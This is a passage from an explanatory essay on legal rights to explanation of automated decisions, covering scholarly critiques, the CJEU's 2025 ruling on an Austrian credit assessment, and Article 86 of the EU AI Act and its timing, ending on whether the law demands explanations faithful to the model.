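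Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that winning this argument would help people much. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives individuals a right that few have the time, money or expertise to use. An explanation of one person's case also can't reveal discrimination against a group. They put more hope in certification by outsiders and in duties on companies, such as assessing a system's risks before using it. Aïvodji and colleagues' work on fairwashing later strengthened their case.

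In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas raised a problem that even perfect explanations would not solve. They distinguished models that people can't understand from models whose rules make no intuitive sense. Suppose the lender takes five points off anyone who fills in the form in capital letters, because such applicants have defaulted more often. Everyone can understand this rule, but that doesn't tell them whether it is fair or why it works. Perhaps older people or immigrants use capital letters more often.

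People normally judge a rule by whether it makes sense to them, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted developers to document why they had chosen their goal, data and features. This is a good argument against treating an explanation as a justification, but explanations are still useful, because the applicant has to learn about the capital letters before she can demand a reason for the rule.

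### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the legal dispute on February 27, 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, assessed her automatically. Her credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by giving her no meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment and no adequate reason for withholding it. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

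The CJEU answered, as summarized in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. So people have a right to an explanation of their own case, at least when the decision is automated.

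A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. National law can't deny her access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. By contrast, Wisconsin's highest court let judges use COMPAS while its formula stayed secret. The comparison isn't exact, because European police and criminal courts come under a separate data protection law.

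### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to decisions that rely on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, education and credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

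Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. It should therefore matter most when an employee makes the decision with help from an AI system, the case that worried Wachter and colleagues. The organization using the system must provide the explanation, but it may have bought the system and know little about how it works.

The Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026, and an amending law published that July left it in place, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). But the amendment postponed the rules for the listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so its own date seems to have stayed the same. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules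 that classify them don't apply until the end of 2027, so someone refused a job in December 2026 probably can't rely on it yet.

### Does the law require faithfulness?

Leonelli cites Edwards and Veale for the view that legal rights to explanation are weak because they don't require an explanation to be faithful to the model. That view now seems too broad for the GDPR. A company that describes a surrogate fitted to its credit model may not have described the principles it "actually applied". If the surrogate used race and the model used prior arrests, as in Rudin's example, the description would be false.

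However, the court set no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. It wants explanations to be concise and intelligible, so companies have to leave things out, but the judgment gives no way to tell a fair simplification from a misleading one. For example, a counterfactual can be accurate and still omit that the bank would have approved a man with the same record.

Article 86 offers even less. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that an AI system scored her application, that a manager reviewed the score and that lack of experience was the main reason. That explanation might count as clear and meaningful even though it doesn't describe how the system produced the score. Courts will have to decide whether an explanation can be meaningful if it is wrong about the model.

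Enforcement is also difficult because, as Le Merrer and Trédan proved, one customer can't tell from one explanation whether it gives the real reason. The GDPR lets a data protection authority audit a company and demand the information it needs, even if nobody has complained. The authority could therefore check an explanation by running the model on altered applications, but the customer has no such powers. A lender with an interpretable model could send the woman its table of points, along with her score of 56 and the 60 she needed, and anyone could check the sum.

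The wording of a law shows what companies must tell their customers, but not whether they comply. To find out, researchers would have to collect the explanations that lenders send and test them against the lenders' models, which usually requires the lenders' cooperation or a court order.
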